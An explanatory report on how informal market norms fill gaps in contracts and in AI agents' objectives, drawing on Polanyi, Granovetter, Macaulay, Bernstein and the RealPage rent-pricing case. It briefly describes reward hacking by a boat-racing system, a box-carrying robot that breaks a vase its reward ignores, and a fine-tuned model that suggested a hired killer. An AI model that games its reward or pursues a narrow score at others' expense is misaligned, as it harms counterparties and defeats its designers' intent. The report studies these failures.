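# What social embeddedness implies for aligning AI agents that act in markets

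## What it means that markets are socially embedded

Social embeddedness means that economic action depends on ongoing social relations and institutions, not only on prices and contracts. Sociologists and anthropologists use the idea to explain why people in markets mostly keep their word, even when cheating would be profitable and no court would find out. The idea has a new use now that software buys, sells, sets prices and negotiates for people and firms. Such software usually works towards a written goal, but much of what keeps people in markets honest has never been written down.

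A firm that makes cardboard boxes ships 4,000 of them to a bakery and sends an invoice payable in thirty days. The purchase order, delivery note and invoice fix the quantity, price, address and due date, but do not cover what happens if 200 boxes arrive crushed. In practice, the bakery's buyer calls, and the supplier takes 200 boxes off the bill without asking for photographs. When the bakery needs a rush order before a holiday a few months later, the supplier finds room for it. The buyer does not invent crushed boxes or delay payment until day ninety, even though the supplier would be unlikely to sue over such a small bill. The supplier shipped before being paid because he expected all this. Expectations of this kind are informal norms, unwritten rules of conduct that people in a trade expect each other to follow and are willing to punish each other for breaking.

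The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported in 1963 that American businesses often settled disputes without looking at the contract, and that lawsuits for breach seemed to be rare. *Economic Action and Social Structure* (Granovetter, 1985) quotes a purchasing agent from that study, who said that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you hope to deal again. Some of the businessmen disliked careful contracts because a partner who has agreed to every detail tends to deliver only what was agreed.

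### Polanyi and the economy inside society

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the idea its best-known early form in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that in almost every society before the nineteenth century, people produced and distributed goods out of duty, custom and concern for their standing. His main example was the Trobriand Islands in Melanesia, where a man gave the best of his crop to his sister's household and gained a good reputation but little material return. Islanders also carried shell armbands and necklaces around a ring of islands, without written records or profit, on a circuit that could take up to ten years. Many such societies had markets, but these played only a secondary role. In medieval European towns, guilds and town authorities set wages and the number of apprentices instead of leaving them to supply and demand.

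Polanyi thought that industrial society reversed this arrangement. A self-regulating market requires everything that goes into production, including labour, land and money, to have a price that governments leave alone. Economic life therefore had to separate from the institutions that had contained it, and society had to adapt to the market. He stressed that states did much of this deliberately. England had nothing like a free labour market until it had repealed its old statute regulating craft labour in 1813–14 and the Elizabethan Poor Law in 1834.

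Historians have disputed Polanyi's dating of the shift to market society. *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society* (Hodgson, 2016) reviews evidence that ancient Rome and Babylonia had developed markets with moving prices. It also shows that Polanyi used "economic" inconsistently, sometimes for a motive (gain) and sometimes for an activity (producing and distributing goods). Hodgson still accepts that market-dominated production took over at some point. The harder problem for this report is whether the break was complete. If market society had fully separated trade from social obligation, the box supplier would not ship first, and software would have little obligation left to erode.

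### Granovetter's argument

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter thought that trade in early societies was less embedded than Polanyi's followers claimed, and that trade in modern societies is much more embedded than economists allowed. His 1985 essay begins by rejecting two pictures of the trader.

In the undersocialised view, a trader is an isolated individual who calculates his own self-interest. He doesn't need to know anyone in a textbook competitive market, because it has so many buyers and sellers that he can replace a seller who cheats him. Cheating becomes a problem when he has no alternative seller or has already spent money adapting to a particular partner. Economists who noticed this in the 1970s answered that institutions deter cheating, for example through detailed contracts or pay that arrives only after years of service. Granovetter replied that such devices substitute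 for trust rather than produce it. They also give every rational person a reason to look for a way around them.

In *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes*, Granovetter (2005) defines trust as confidence that others will do the right thing despite clear incentives to do otherwise. By this definition, a buyer who relies only on the seller's incentives does not trust the seller. In *A Theoretical Agenda for Economic Sociology*, Granovetter (2000) adds that if everyone reasoned like that buyer, people would spend their days hiding their real incentives. He grants that people often rely on incentives but argues that business could not run on them alone. Many economists would object that a well-designed incentive is all the trust anybody needs.

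The oversocialised picture errs in the other direction, by assuming that people have absorbed their society's norms so thoroughly that they obey without thinking. Granovetter allowed that some general morality exists, since otherwise nobody would hand a petrol station attendant a twenty-dollar note for five dollars' worth of petrol. But it is not universal, as some stations demand exact change after dark. He thought general morality was the main explanation only in cases like a traveller's tip at a roadside restaurant far from home, where the two people are strangers, are unlikely to meet again, and have no acquaintances in common. Even there, he doubted that people would follow it if the cost were large.

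Both pictures leave out the trader's history with a particular partner. One trader consults his payoffs and the other consults a rule in his head, but real buyers most want to know how their past dealings with this partner went. Those dealings give them information that is easy to get, detailed and, in their view, accurate. The partner also has an economic reason not to spoil future business, and a long association usually adds social expectations to the economic ones. Granovetter illustrates the difference such relationships make with the example of a fire. Strangers in a burning theatre may trample each other on the way to the door, each acting rationally given what the rest may do, but families in burning houses do not, because each member is confident that the others can be counted on.

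Granovetter then applied his argument to the economist Oliver Williamson's theory of why firms do some things in-house and buy others on the market. Williamson held that where dealings are uncertain, frequent and dependent on investments that are useless elsewhere, no contract can foresee everything and the parties will exploit the gaps, so a single firm with a boss does better. Granovetter thought Williamson overestimated both the cheating in markets and the power of bosses to keep order within firms. House-builders in Massachusetts rarely used more than two or three subcontractors in any one trade, although plenty of others were available and fixed-price contracts gave all of them a reason to skimp. Inside a large chemical plant, managers who learned of a surprise stock count in advance cooperated to hide parts in basements and pits. These are only a few cases, as Granovetter acknowledged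 about the chemical plant, but they show that order can exist without a hierarchy and fail within one. That is enough reason to look to relations between people for an explanation. Brian Uzzi later examined such ties in detail in a study of garment firms.

The essay also warns that trust makes fraud possible. An embezzler needs colleagues who let him near the accounts, and bid-rigging needs a group whose members can rely on one another to keep quiet. Diamond merchants seal valuable deals with a handshake because they watch each other closely, yet their trade has also produced notorious inside thefts and, in 1982, a murder to cover up false invoices. So a market is not necessarily worse off when it loses some of its embeddedness. Purchasing software with no personal ties to suppliers might end a kickback scheme as readily as it ends a decent working relationship.

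### Whether the concept explains anything

The main criticism comes from *The elusive market* (Krippner, 2002), which argues that sociologists declared markets embedded but then studied friendships and long business ties, leaving the market itself to economists. As a result, a quick sale between strangers came to seem outside social life. Krippner argues that it is as social as any other sale, because a history of politics, law and conflict has produced two people who both accept the rules under which they exchange. She restated her criticism and Granovetter replied in a conference debate printed in *Polanyi Symposium* (Krippner, Granovetter and colleagues, 2004).

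*The Great Transformation of Embeddedness* (Beckert, 2007) also argues that the term "embeddedness" is vague. Polanyi, who hardly used the word, meant the institutions that hold markets in check, while Granovetter meant networks of personal ties. Beckert's more serious objection is that the term offers a general answer without specifying the problems it is meant to solve. He identifies three: how traders value goods, cope with competition, and cooperate when the other side might cheat.

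Granovetter told the symposium that he seldom used the term "embeddedness" any more, because others had used it so broadly that it meant almost nothing. He said that his 1985 essay had dealt only with proximate causes, and that he had always treated networks as a middle level between individuals and institutions. He agreed that even an impersonal market rests on a culture and a set of rules. His example was the Chicago options exchange, whose founders first had to persuade people that trading options was not gambling. Fred Block, another sociologist at the symposium, went further, arguing that markets are always embedded, morally as well as legally. He cited a Kansas City pharmacist who had diluted patients' cancer drugs to pay his own bills.

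The reply works, but if every market is embedded, the word no longer distinguishes one market from another, and any useful claim has to name the norm or relationship it is about. The wider sense is still worth keeping when the traders are software, because many of their deals may be single purchases from strangers, which depend little on personal networks and mostly on general decency and shared rules. Of Beckert's problems, cooperation under the risk of being cheated matters most here.

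### AI agents as traders

An AI market agent is a software system that searches, prices, negotiates or transacts on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other side of the trade, whether a human, a company or another agent, is the counterparty. Newer agents run on large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge quantities of human writing and can then operate a browser or a digital wallet. Simpler pricing algorithms also fit the definition and have been in use for longer. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that algorithms already drive prices on digital platforms and entered Germany's retail petrol market in 2017.

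Shopping agents are still rare. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. In the same period a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. A Stripe economist said that the technology was three months old and that customers who tried it seemed to come back. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. Because there is so little agent shopping to observe, most evidence about its effect on norms has to come from experiments and from pricing software.

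Aligning an agent means getting it to do what people intend. This is usually difficult because designers cannot state everything they want, a problem Hadfield and Koh compare to the gaps in any contract. An agent may optimise hard while nobody is sure what it is optimising. In markets, it is also unclear whose intentions count. A bakery may be delighted with an agent that presses the box supplier for harsh terms, but the supplier and the rest of the trade may not be.

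An agent comes to resemble the undersocialised trader through its explicit objective, the stated goal or score, such as profit or price paid, that it is trained or instructed to optimise. Suppose the bakery tells its agent to get usable boxes at the lowest cost this month. The score leaves out the rush order the supplier once squeezed in and his readiness to take a complaint on trust. The agent therefore has a reason to claim for every doubtful box and to switch to a rival who is a fraction of a cent cheaper. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to make searching and comparing easier, which would make switching easier too and push real markets towards the textbook one, where traders simply move on. A longer horizon could change the agent's calculation, since next year's favours also have value.

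The resemblance has limits, because a language model learns from human writing, which is full of apologies, thank-you notes, haggling, and complaints about customers who do not pay. Developers then train it further to give answers that human raters prefer. Hadfield and Koh cite some studies in which models behave like textbook economic agents and others in which they depart from the textbook in the way people do. An agent built on such a model may well be polite and fair without being instructed to be.

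An agent that had learned good manners this way would still be oversocialised in Granovetter's terms, because it would apply the same general rules of conduct to everyone. It might treat the box supplier decently, but it wouldn't know that he has dealt with the bakery for eleven years unless somebody gave it that record, and it would also need a reason to care. Learned manners may also be fragile. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers had trained to write insecure computer code, and which then suggested a hired killer to a user with marital troubles. Training an agent hard on profit might also change its conduct far outside the subject of the training. Analogies with human traders can't settle this, and Hadfield and Koh warn against relying on them, partly because small differences between people and agents can grow large once many agents interact.

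### The erosion hypothesis

The erosion hypothesis is that AI agents optimising explicit objectives weaken the informal norms, trust and reciprocity that markets rely on. (Reciprocity means returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm, even when doing so leaves one worse off.) The hypothesis combines three claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Agents omit norms. In the same trade, an agent with an explicit objective keeps informal norms less often than the person it replaces. This is false if agents keep them equally often, or more often, as they might if they learned the norms from human writing.
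2. People respond by omitting norms too. Those who deal with agents, or through them, become less trusting and less generous themselves. This is false if people put software in a category of its own and go on treating each other as before.
3. The loss spreads. Norms weaken even in trades where no agent takes part. This is false if the damage stays where the agents are, or if traders who still keep the norms manage to find one another and deal among themselves.

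Agents could be ruthless without it bothering people. People could also withdraw their goodwill from agents that behave well, simply because nobody expects gratitude from a program. The effect could also be the opposite at every step, with reliable agents making people more willing to ship goods before being paid. In each case the proper comparison is with actual human traders, some of whom pay late, pad their invoices and take kickbacks.

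## How unwritten norms fill the gaps in contracts and in AI objectives

A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, including the bakery's order for boxes, and traders rely on informal norms to cover what the contracts leave out. An AI market agent's objective also has gaps, and what the agent does in those gaps depends on whether anything else guides it.

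### Why contracts have gaps and how the law fills them

Economists compare real contracts with an ideal called the complete contingent contract, which specifies the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why nobody writes one. People fail to foresee some situations, and decide that drafting terms for others would cost more than it is worth. Some facts are plain to both parties but too expensive to prove in court, such as whether a supplier packed his boxes carefully. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, or because raising a subject would reveal something they want to keep private. Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. When a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither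 side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

When such a case reaches a court, the judge may find an implied term, an obligation the parties never wrote down but the court treats as part of their bargain. American judges draw many of these terms from custom. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on which states base their sales law, lists three sources. New York's version defines a "course of performance" as conduct under the present contract that the other side knew about and accepted without objection. A "course of dealing" is the parties' conduct in their earlier contracts. A "usage of trade" is a practice so regular in a trade that people are justified in expecting it. If the bakery has taken boxes two days late all year without complaint, a judge may conclude that the delivery date in the order was never strict.

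The Code also imposes a general duty of good faith, which under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-304* applies to the performance and enforcement of every contract. A textbook from Lumen Learning quotes the definition of good faith as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". To apply the second half of that definition, a judge must look to the trade's own standards.

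English law gives less help, because it has traditionally recognised no implied duty of good faith in carrying out a contract, as Younesi (2026) explains in *Beyond Relational Contracts* while arguing for a change. The courts have made an exception for "relational" contracts, which Peters & Peters' *Mind the gap* describes as long commitments that need mutual trust and in which the parties expect a loyalty that the written terms do not spell out. Economists use the same phrase for an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value their future relationship, whether or not a court would enforce it. The legal exception may be shrinking. In a 2026 case, a contractor, Svella Connect, complained that Virgin Media had cut its work after a change of management, pressed it to accept worse rates and tried to force it out. Virgin Media replied that this was ordinary commercial conduct. Solicitors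 Journal's *Svella Connect v Virgin Media* reports that the judgment reined in implied duties of good faith, and notes the court's remark that earlier cases had treated the label "relational" as decisive. An AI agent that obeys the law may therefore still do things that people in the trade consider shabby, and how much of this the law allows depends partly on where the agent trades.

### What manufacturers did with their contracts

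Most gaps in contracts never reach a judge. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms about how firms dealt with these gaps. He warned that his sample might be biased, because all but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, 17 made machinery and none made food or textiles.

Many of these firms had no agreed contract to consult. Buyers sent orders with their own terms printed on the back, sellers replied on forms with contradictory terms, and a clerk with hundreds of forms to process checked only that the fronts matched. One packaging manufacturer audited its orders for five days in each of four years and found that it had failed to agree on terms or form a contract in 59.5% to 75% of them, even though it printed the packaging with the customer's design and could not sell it to anyone else.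 Seven of the people Macaulay interviewed said that their firms regularly used a type of supply contract that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. None of the seven thought this mattered, including three company lawyers who already knew about it.

Business custom on cancelled orders differed from contract law. Under the law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller's expenses and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when he called these cancellations breaches of contract, because they saw nothing wrong with them.

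Macaulay argued that firms had other ways to discipline each other. Nearly everyone accepted that a firm should honour its commitments and stand behind its product. Salesmen put pressure on their own factories because they would have to face angry customers, and some had dealt with the same purchasing agent for 25 years. Buyers wanted their suppliers' goodwill in case of shortages. Buyers known to be unusually demanding got only what they could force out of their suppliers. Firms turned to the courts mostly when they had no business relationship left to protect, as when a car manufacturer had cancelled a dealer's franchise and left him with a lease and tools that fitted no other make.

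Attitudes to contracts also varied within each firm. Sales staff opposed them as another obstacle to a sale, and purchasing agents thought them a waste of time. Treasurers, controllers and auditors favoured them because they define and limit risk. If the finance department chooses what purchasing software maximises, a program built to the controller's priorities replaces the person who used to take the supplier's call. Macaulay's study cannot show how much a firm would lose by this, because it records what a small group of manufacturers told him and has no figures for what their flexibility cost or earned.

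### Two sets of norms in the grain trade

American grain and feed merchants could have had custom enforced in their disputes but chose not to. Their trade body, the National Grain and Feed Association, has arbitrated disputes between members since 1896, using arbitrators from the trade who know its customs better than any judge. In *Merchant law in a merchant court*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found that these arbitrators don't let custom or the parties' past conduct override a written contract or the association's written rules. She argues that merchants follow relationship-preserving norms as long as they hope to keep trading with each other, and want an arbitrator to apply stricter "end-game" norms once that hope has gone.

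Bernstein (2007), in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, gives the example of a buyer who keeps some stock in hand and regularly accepts late deliveries, as long as he thinks the seller took proper steps to be on time. Sellers know this, so they do not spend money on extra precautions and may quote him a lower price. But he wants to keep his right to demand punctual delivery, in case a seller starts putting him last because he is accommodating. He cannot write this policy into the contract, since neither side could say exactly what the proper steps are or prove cheaply that the seller took them. If a court would treat his past patience as a change to the contract, he could lose that right by being lenient, so he has a reason to object to every late delivery.

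The cotton trade appears to work similarly. Cotton mills told Bernstein in a 1997 survey that they tried to settle matters between themselves and went to arbitration only as a last resort. A significant share of the disputes that reached the industry's Board of Appeals were between firms that did not intend to deal with each other again.

An AI agent that always enforces the written terms would therefore apply end-game norms from the first late truck. The contract would entitle it to do so, and it might win every claim. But sellers would then take the extra precautions and charge for them, so the buyer would pay for strictness he rarely needed. An agent that always forgave would also do badly, because no seller would hurry for it. Following the merchants' practice requires judging why a particular truck is late and whether the relationship has a future.

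*In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy*, by the legal scholars Kraus and Walt, accepts that both sets of norms exist but disputes how much this matters. Its example is a horse seller who always takes back a lame horse but would deny that he had to. Kraus and Walt think most regular conduct in a trade reflects what people believe they owe, while optional favours occur mainly in long relationships, and many sales happen outside these. They add that the grain merchants are a special case, because their association had already turned the useful customs into detailed written rules.

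The disagreement arises from a problem that AI agents would also face. Kraus and Walt imagine a contract for ten bushels of wheat a month under which the seller, short of grain, delivers eight and the buyer says nothing. The buyer may be forgiving a breach each month, or both sides may understand "ten" to mean "eight in a bad year". The deliveries would be the same either way. An agent trained on years of purchase records would learn that eight bushels usually pass without complaint, but not whether anybody thought eight was enough. Customs can also be vague or purely local. Kraus and Walt cite hay dealers early in the last century who could not agree whether a carload was ten tons or twelve.

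A developer might try to avoid the problem by writing the forgiveness into the agent's instructions. Bernstein's reasoning suggests that this could backfire if suppliers found out, because they would then count on the favour and treat it as part of the price.

### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI agents face the same problem as people who draft contracts. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, and the formula for that reward corresponds to the contract. Designers, like lawyers, cannot anticipate everything. When OpenAI researchers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, they did not expect it to circle a cluster of targets and never finish the race. Careful engineering also costs money, as careful drafting does. Designers leave out goals that no known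 training method can teach, much as lawyers leave out facts that no court could verify. They also put off some decisions, intending to revise the reward once they have seen the system work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

They argue that a designer can have a conflict of interest with an AI agent, much as an employer can with an employee. A human employee has interests of her own, and her employer has to pay her to put his first. An AI agent has only the goal that its designer gave it, but when the stated reward departs from what the designer really wants, the agent will pursue the reward at the designer's expense.

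Their main example, taken from an earlier paper on accidents in machine learning, is a robot that carries boxes across a room. The designer trains it in an empty room and rewards it for each box. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. Suppose the owner instead hires a woman and pays her per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either. She walks around the vase. If she broke it, the owner might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear of it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Those consequences are part of her real contract, although the written one mentions only boxes.

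From this they conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need norms from outside the reward that a designer writes for a particular task. They credit the idea to Granovetter's 1985 essay, but their version is broader than his point about a trader's history with a particular partner, since the rules that protect the vase would apply even to a worker on her first day among strangers.

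"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" considers a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes and may break a vase in its path. The paper argues that giving the robot a list of norms would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless those people believe that it is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods. The robot would have to predict what the people around it would condemn, and count a predicted condemnation as a loss even when nobody is there to impose a penalty, much as people feel guilt. Later work calls the ability to detect and adjust to a community's norms "normative competence."

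Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support the conjecture with examples and an analogy, but offer no proof or experiment. The conjecture also faces two difficulties. First, an agent built on a language model already gets part of the outside knowledge from its training, such as the knowledge that movers should steer around vases. It may still give that knowledge no weight against its score, and it will know less about the habits of one regional box trade, which few people have written about. Second, communities sometimes condemn the wrong things. A bid-rigging ring, for example, punishes members who offer an honest price. An agent that had learned to predict and avoid the ring's disapproval would pass the conjecture's test, even though the public would pay more as a result.

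### Strong rewards for what is easy to measure

Weighing a norm against a score is hard because the score is usually easier to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply their result to AI. When a worker has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better with a weaker incentive, and sometimes with none. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a bonus for pupils' test scores would give a teacher a reason to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better.

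Suppose the bakery's human buyer has ten hours a week. Her first five hours of haggling save 3 each, and any further hours save 1 each. Her first five hours of looking after suppliers are worth 4 each, and further hours are worth nothing. Only the savings from haggling appear in the accounts. On a fixed salary, she does what the owner asks and splits her time evenly, which produces 15 + 20 = 35. If the owner gives her a tenth of the measured savings, she haggles for all ten hours and produces 15 + 5 = 20. Even if the bonus also persuades her to work two extra hours, the total rises only to 22.

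The result needs adjusting for AI agents, because software does not run short of hours. Looking after suppliers and cutting costs still compete when one decision helps the first and harms the second. Suppose a storm delays the box supplier, who asks the bakery to waive the contract's penalty for late delivery. Waiving it costs the bakery 2 this quarter but earns goodwill worth 5 later, through rush orders and priority when boxes are scarce, for a net gain of 3. An agent scored on this quarter's margin correctly calculates that refusing gives it a higher score, because the score includes the loss of 2 but not the later gain of 5.

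The bakery could add a rule that the agent must waive penalties after a storm, but LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, explain why that may disappoint. When the limits and the quantity to be maximised are all linear, a best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, right at the limits. They acknowledge that more complicated problems can have their best solutions well inside the limits. But they reason that if a company could earn more once a law was repealed, it must already be operating at the edge of that law, and companies' lobbying suggests that many are. An agent with a rule about storms would still collect the penalty after a flood that didn't meet the rule's definition of a storm.

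LaCroix and Bengio prefer broad principles that people apply with judgement, such as "do no harm". They argue by analogy with the history of AI, where systems that learned from examples overtook systems built on hand-written rules at translation and image recognition. That analogy is weaker for trade customs, because a translation system can learn from millions of sentences, while a bakery and its supplier may have had only a few difficult conversations in many years.

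Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the measured reward. This works on a person because she has other reasons to look after suppliers, such as habit, pride or liking them. A language model may have something comparable in the norms it learned from human writing, and a weak incentive might leave those norms intact. A simple pricing algorithm is guided only by its reward, so weakening the reward for margin would just make it worse at pricing.

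### Rent-setting software and what people think is fair

Landlords have used such software for years. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to managers of large apartment buildings. For much of their history, the programs used private data from competing landlords. *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* (ProPublica, 2022) reported that the software discouraged managers from bargaining with tenants. Jeffrey Roper, who helped develop it, told ProPublica that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated prices. Managers could reject the recommendations, but former employees said managers adopted as many as 90% of them, a figure RealPage disputes.

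Many people regard what Roper thought an error as ordinary decency. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reported telephone surveys of residents of Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair. In another, a landlord raised the rent to cover higher costs, although his tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move out, and 75% found this acceptable. But 91% thought it unfair when a landlord added $40 a month because he had learned that the tenant had taken a job near the house and was unlikely to leave. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people feel entitled to the terms they are used to and allow a firm to protect its usual profit, but object when it raises prices merely because the customer cannot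 easily go elsewhere. The objective of maximising revenue does not distinguish between the two rent increases unless someone builds the distinction in.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) compared buildings that used pricing software with others in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. The buildings with software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad ones. From their model, they also inferred that landlords using the same software were in effect coordinating, which added about $25 a month to the average rent. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, the White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated that tenants in the affected buildings paid about $70 a month extra.

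The lawsuits concern that coordination. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 for helping landlords share information instead of competing, and later added several large landlords to the case. In October 2025, 26 property companies agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle a class action by tenants. The following month, the department announced a settlement with RealPage that needed a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, to train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old, and to accept a monitor.

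Because of the coordination, the case is weaker evidence for the erosion hypothesis than Roper's remark suggests. Competing landlords who pool their data can raise rents even if their staff were never lenient with tenants, and the estimates do not separate the effect of coordination from the effect of reduced leniency. It is also unclear whether the empathy was a norm in every case. Some leasing agents may have been respecting a tenant's reasonable expectations, while others may have been giving away the owner's money to avoid an argument. The case does show that a developer noticed human leniency, judged it to be a fault and sold a product that reduced it.

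### Would a wider or longer-run objective be enough?

An economist might reply that the agent in the storm was given a bad objective. If the bakery cares about profit over many years, it should score the agent on that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a version of this reply, which they call selling the firm to the agent. In theory, an owner who cannot monitor a manager can sell her the project for a lump sum. If the manager can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk, she keeps everything the project earns and has every reason to run it well. The equivalent for software is a reward that depends on how well the whole business does. A program that tags photographs on a social network might gain or lose points with the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage, all of which would probably suffer if the program applied an offensive label to someone's face.

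In the storm, this works up to a point. Let δ be the value today of 1 received later, and p the chance that the supplier returns the favour. The agent should agree if 5δp > 2, which means δp > 0.4. An agent that values later money at 90% of its face value needs only a 45% chance of repayment. But p is hard to estimate. Goodwill does not appear in the accounts, and an agent that has always refused concessions has no record of what happens after it grants one, so it could keep refusing for years without seeing evidence that it was wrong.

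A longer horizon does not help a supplier who has no future business to offer. If the box-maker is retiring in the spring, the concession costs 2 and brings nothing back, so an agent maximising long-run profit will collect the penalty. Many human buyers would waive it for an old supplier. A similar problem arises when most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the bakery gets back only 1.5 of the 5 in goodwill, and the other 3.5 goes to nearby firms. Suppliers are more willing to ship to those firms before payment because customers in the town have a good reputation. The concession is still worth making for the town as a whole, but the bakery loses money on it.

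RealPage's customers adopted a wider objective of roughly this kind. According to ProPublica, Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, told investors in 2017 that a large property company used to aim for 97% or 98% occupancy, but found with the software that it made more money by charging higher rents and leaving some apartments empty. A building's total revenue is a broader measure than its occupancy and closer to what the owner wants. Pursuing revenue gave managers less reason to bargain with a tenant who might leave. The wider objective aligned the agent with its principal but made tenants worse off.

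Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would answer that offending people also hurts a firm, through its customers, employees and the press, and that an agent with a wide enough objective would take this into account. How well this protects people depends on what they can do when they are offended. In a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one had raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. A tenant who would have to find a deposit, hire a van and move her children to another school cannot make the same threat over $40 a month.

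## How repeated dealing keeps promises, and what AI agents change in it

The box supplier can threaten to stop dealing with the bakery, while a tenant who cannot afford to move has little to threaten her landlord with. If the supplier and the bakery both expect to gain from future orders, the threat of losing them can keep each honest without a court. Economists call a promise self-enforcing when whoever made it does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Whether a promise is self-enforcing depends on only a few quantities, and AI market agents could change all of them.

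### The condition for a self-enforcing promise

Suppose the bakery has made an unwritten promise to claim only for boxes that arrive damaged. One month it could cheat by falsely claiming that a whole shipment was useless, for a one-time gain of G = 30. The supplier would find out and never deal with the bakery again. The relationship is worth v = 10 a month to the bakery, and its outside option, buying elsewhere, is worth u = 5 a month. If it cheats, the bakery therefore loses v − u = 5 in every later month.

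As in the storm example, δ is the value today of 1 received later, here a month later. It is below 1 partly because of interest and partly because the relationship might end anyway. Next month's loss is then worth δ(v − u) today, the following month's is worth δ²(v − u), and so on. The series δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ), so the bakery keeps its promise as long as

G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − u).

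With δ = 0.9, the fraction is 9 and the future loss is 9 × 5 = 45. That is more than 30, so the promise holds. If other suppliers become easier to find and u rises to 7, the future loss falls to 9 × 3 = 27. The promise then fails, even though the bakery is no greedier and values the supplier just as much. If the bakery cared more about the future, with δ = 0.95, the fraction would be 19 and the loss 19 × 3 = 57, so the promise would hold again.

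The supplier can make the same calculation. Once he expects false claims, he stops trading on trust, and the bakery gets only its outside option of 7 instead of the 10 it got before. An improvement of 2 in its outside option has therefore left it worse off by 3. This happens whenever u is between about 6.7, above which the promise fails, and 10, above which the bakery would prefer to buy elsewhere anyway.

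The calculation assumes that the supplier notices the false claim at once, never forgives it, and does not know when the relationship will end. If both sides knew which month was the last, the bakery would cheat in that month. The supplier would expect this and refuse to trust it then, so the bakery would have no future trust to protect in the month before and would cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first order. The calculation also leaves out decency. A supplier who relies on it is counting only on the bakery's incentives, so he does not trust the bakery in Granovetter's sense.

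### Better contracts and bigger markets

Anything that improves the outside option, including a good formal contract, can make a promise no longer worth keeping. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied an employer who can judge how much a worker contributes but cannot prove it in court. She can pay a formal bonus on something measurable, such as the number of items produced, and promise an informal bonus for work she considers good. She is tempted to deny that the work was good and keep the money. A worker she has cheated will never believe another informal promise, but he will still work under a formal contract that pays enough.

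The employer's outside option is therefore the profit she could make from the formal contract alone. The more closely the measure follows the worker's real contribution, the higher that profit and the less she fears losing his trust. If the measure is good enough, the worker won't believe any promise of an informal bonus, even one that would have led to ideal effort.

The 1993 working paper of the same title gives an example with an interest rate of 8%. A measure's distortion is how far, from day to day, the effect of effort on measured output differs from its effect on real value. A perfect measure has zero distortion. Below a distortion of about 0.9, the employer cannot sustain any informal bonus. Between 0.9 and about 3.2, the employer can promise a larger informal bonus as the measure gets worse.

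Above 3.2, the effect reverses. The formal contract alone would lose money, so an employer who cheated would have to close down. A better measure then makes the relationship more profitable but still leaves her no profitable alternative if she cheats, so she can promise a larger informal bonus. Baker and colleagues point to Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, as a firm that combines formal and informal incentives. It pays workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus for qualities managers judge, such as cooperation and dependability.

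The same reasoning applies to any tool that makes trade easier to verify. At u = 7, the bakery's promise failed because the future loss was only 27, less than the 30 needed to sustain it. A system that photographs every delivery might prevent some arguments and raise v to 10.5. If the bakery still could not safely buy from strangers, u would stay at 7, the future loss would rise to 9 × 3.5 = 31.5, and the promise would hold again. If the photographs also made it safe to buy from strangers, u might rise by more than v, which would make the promise weaker than before.

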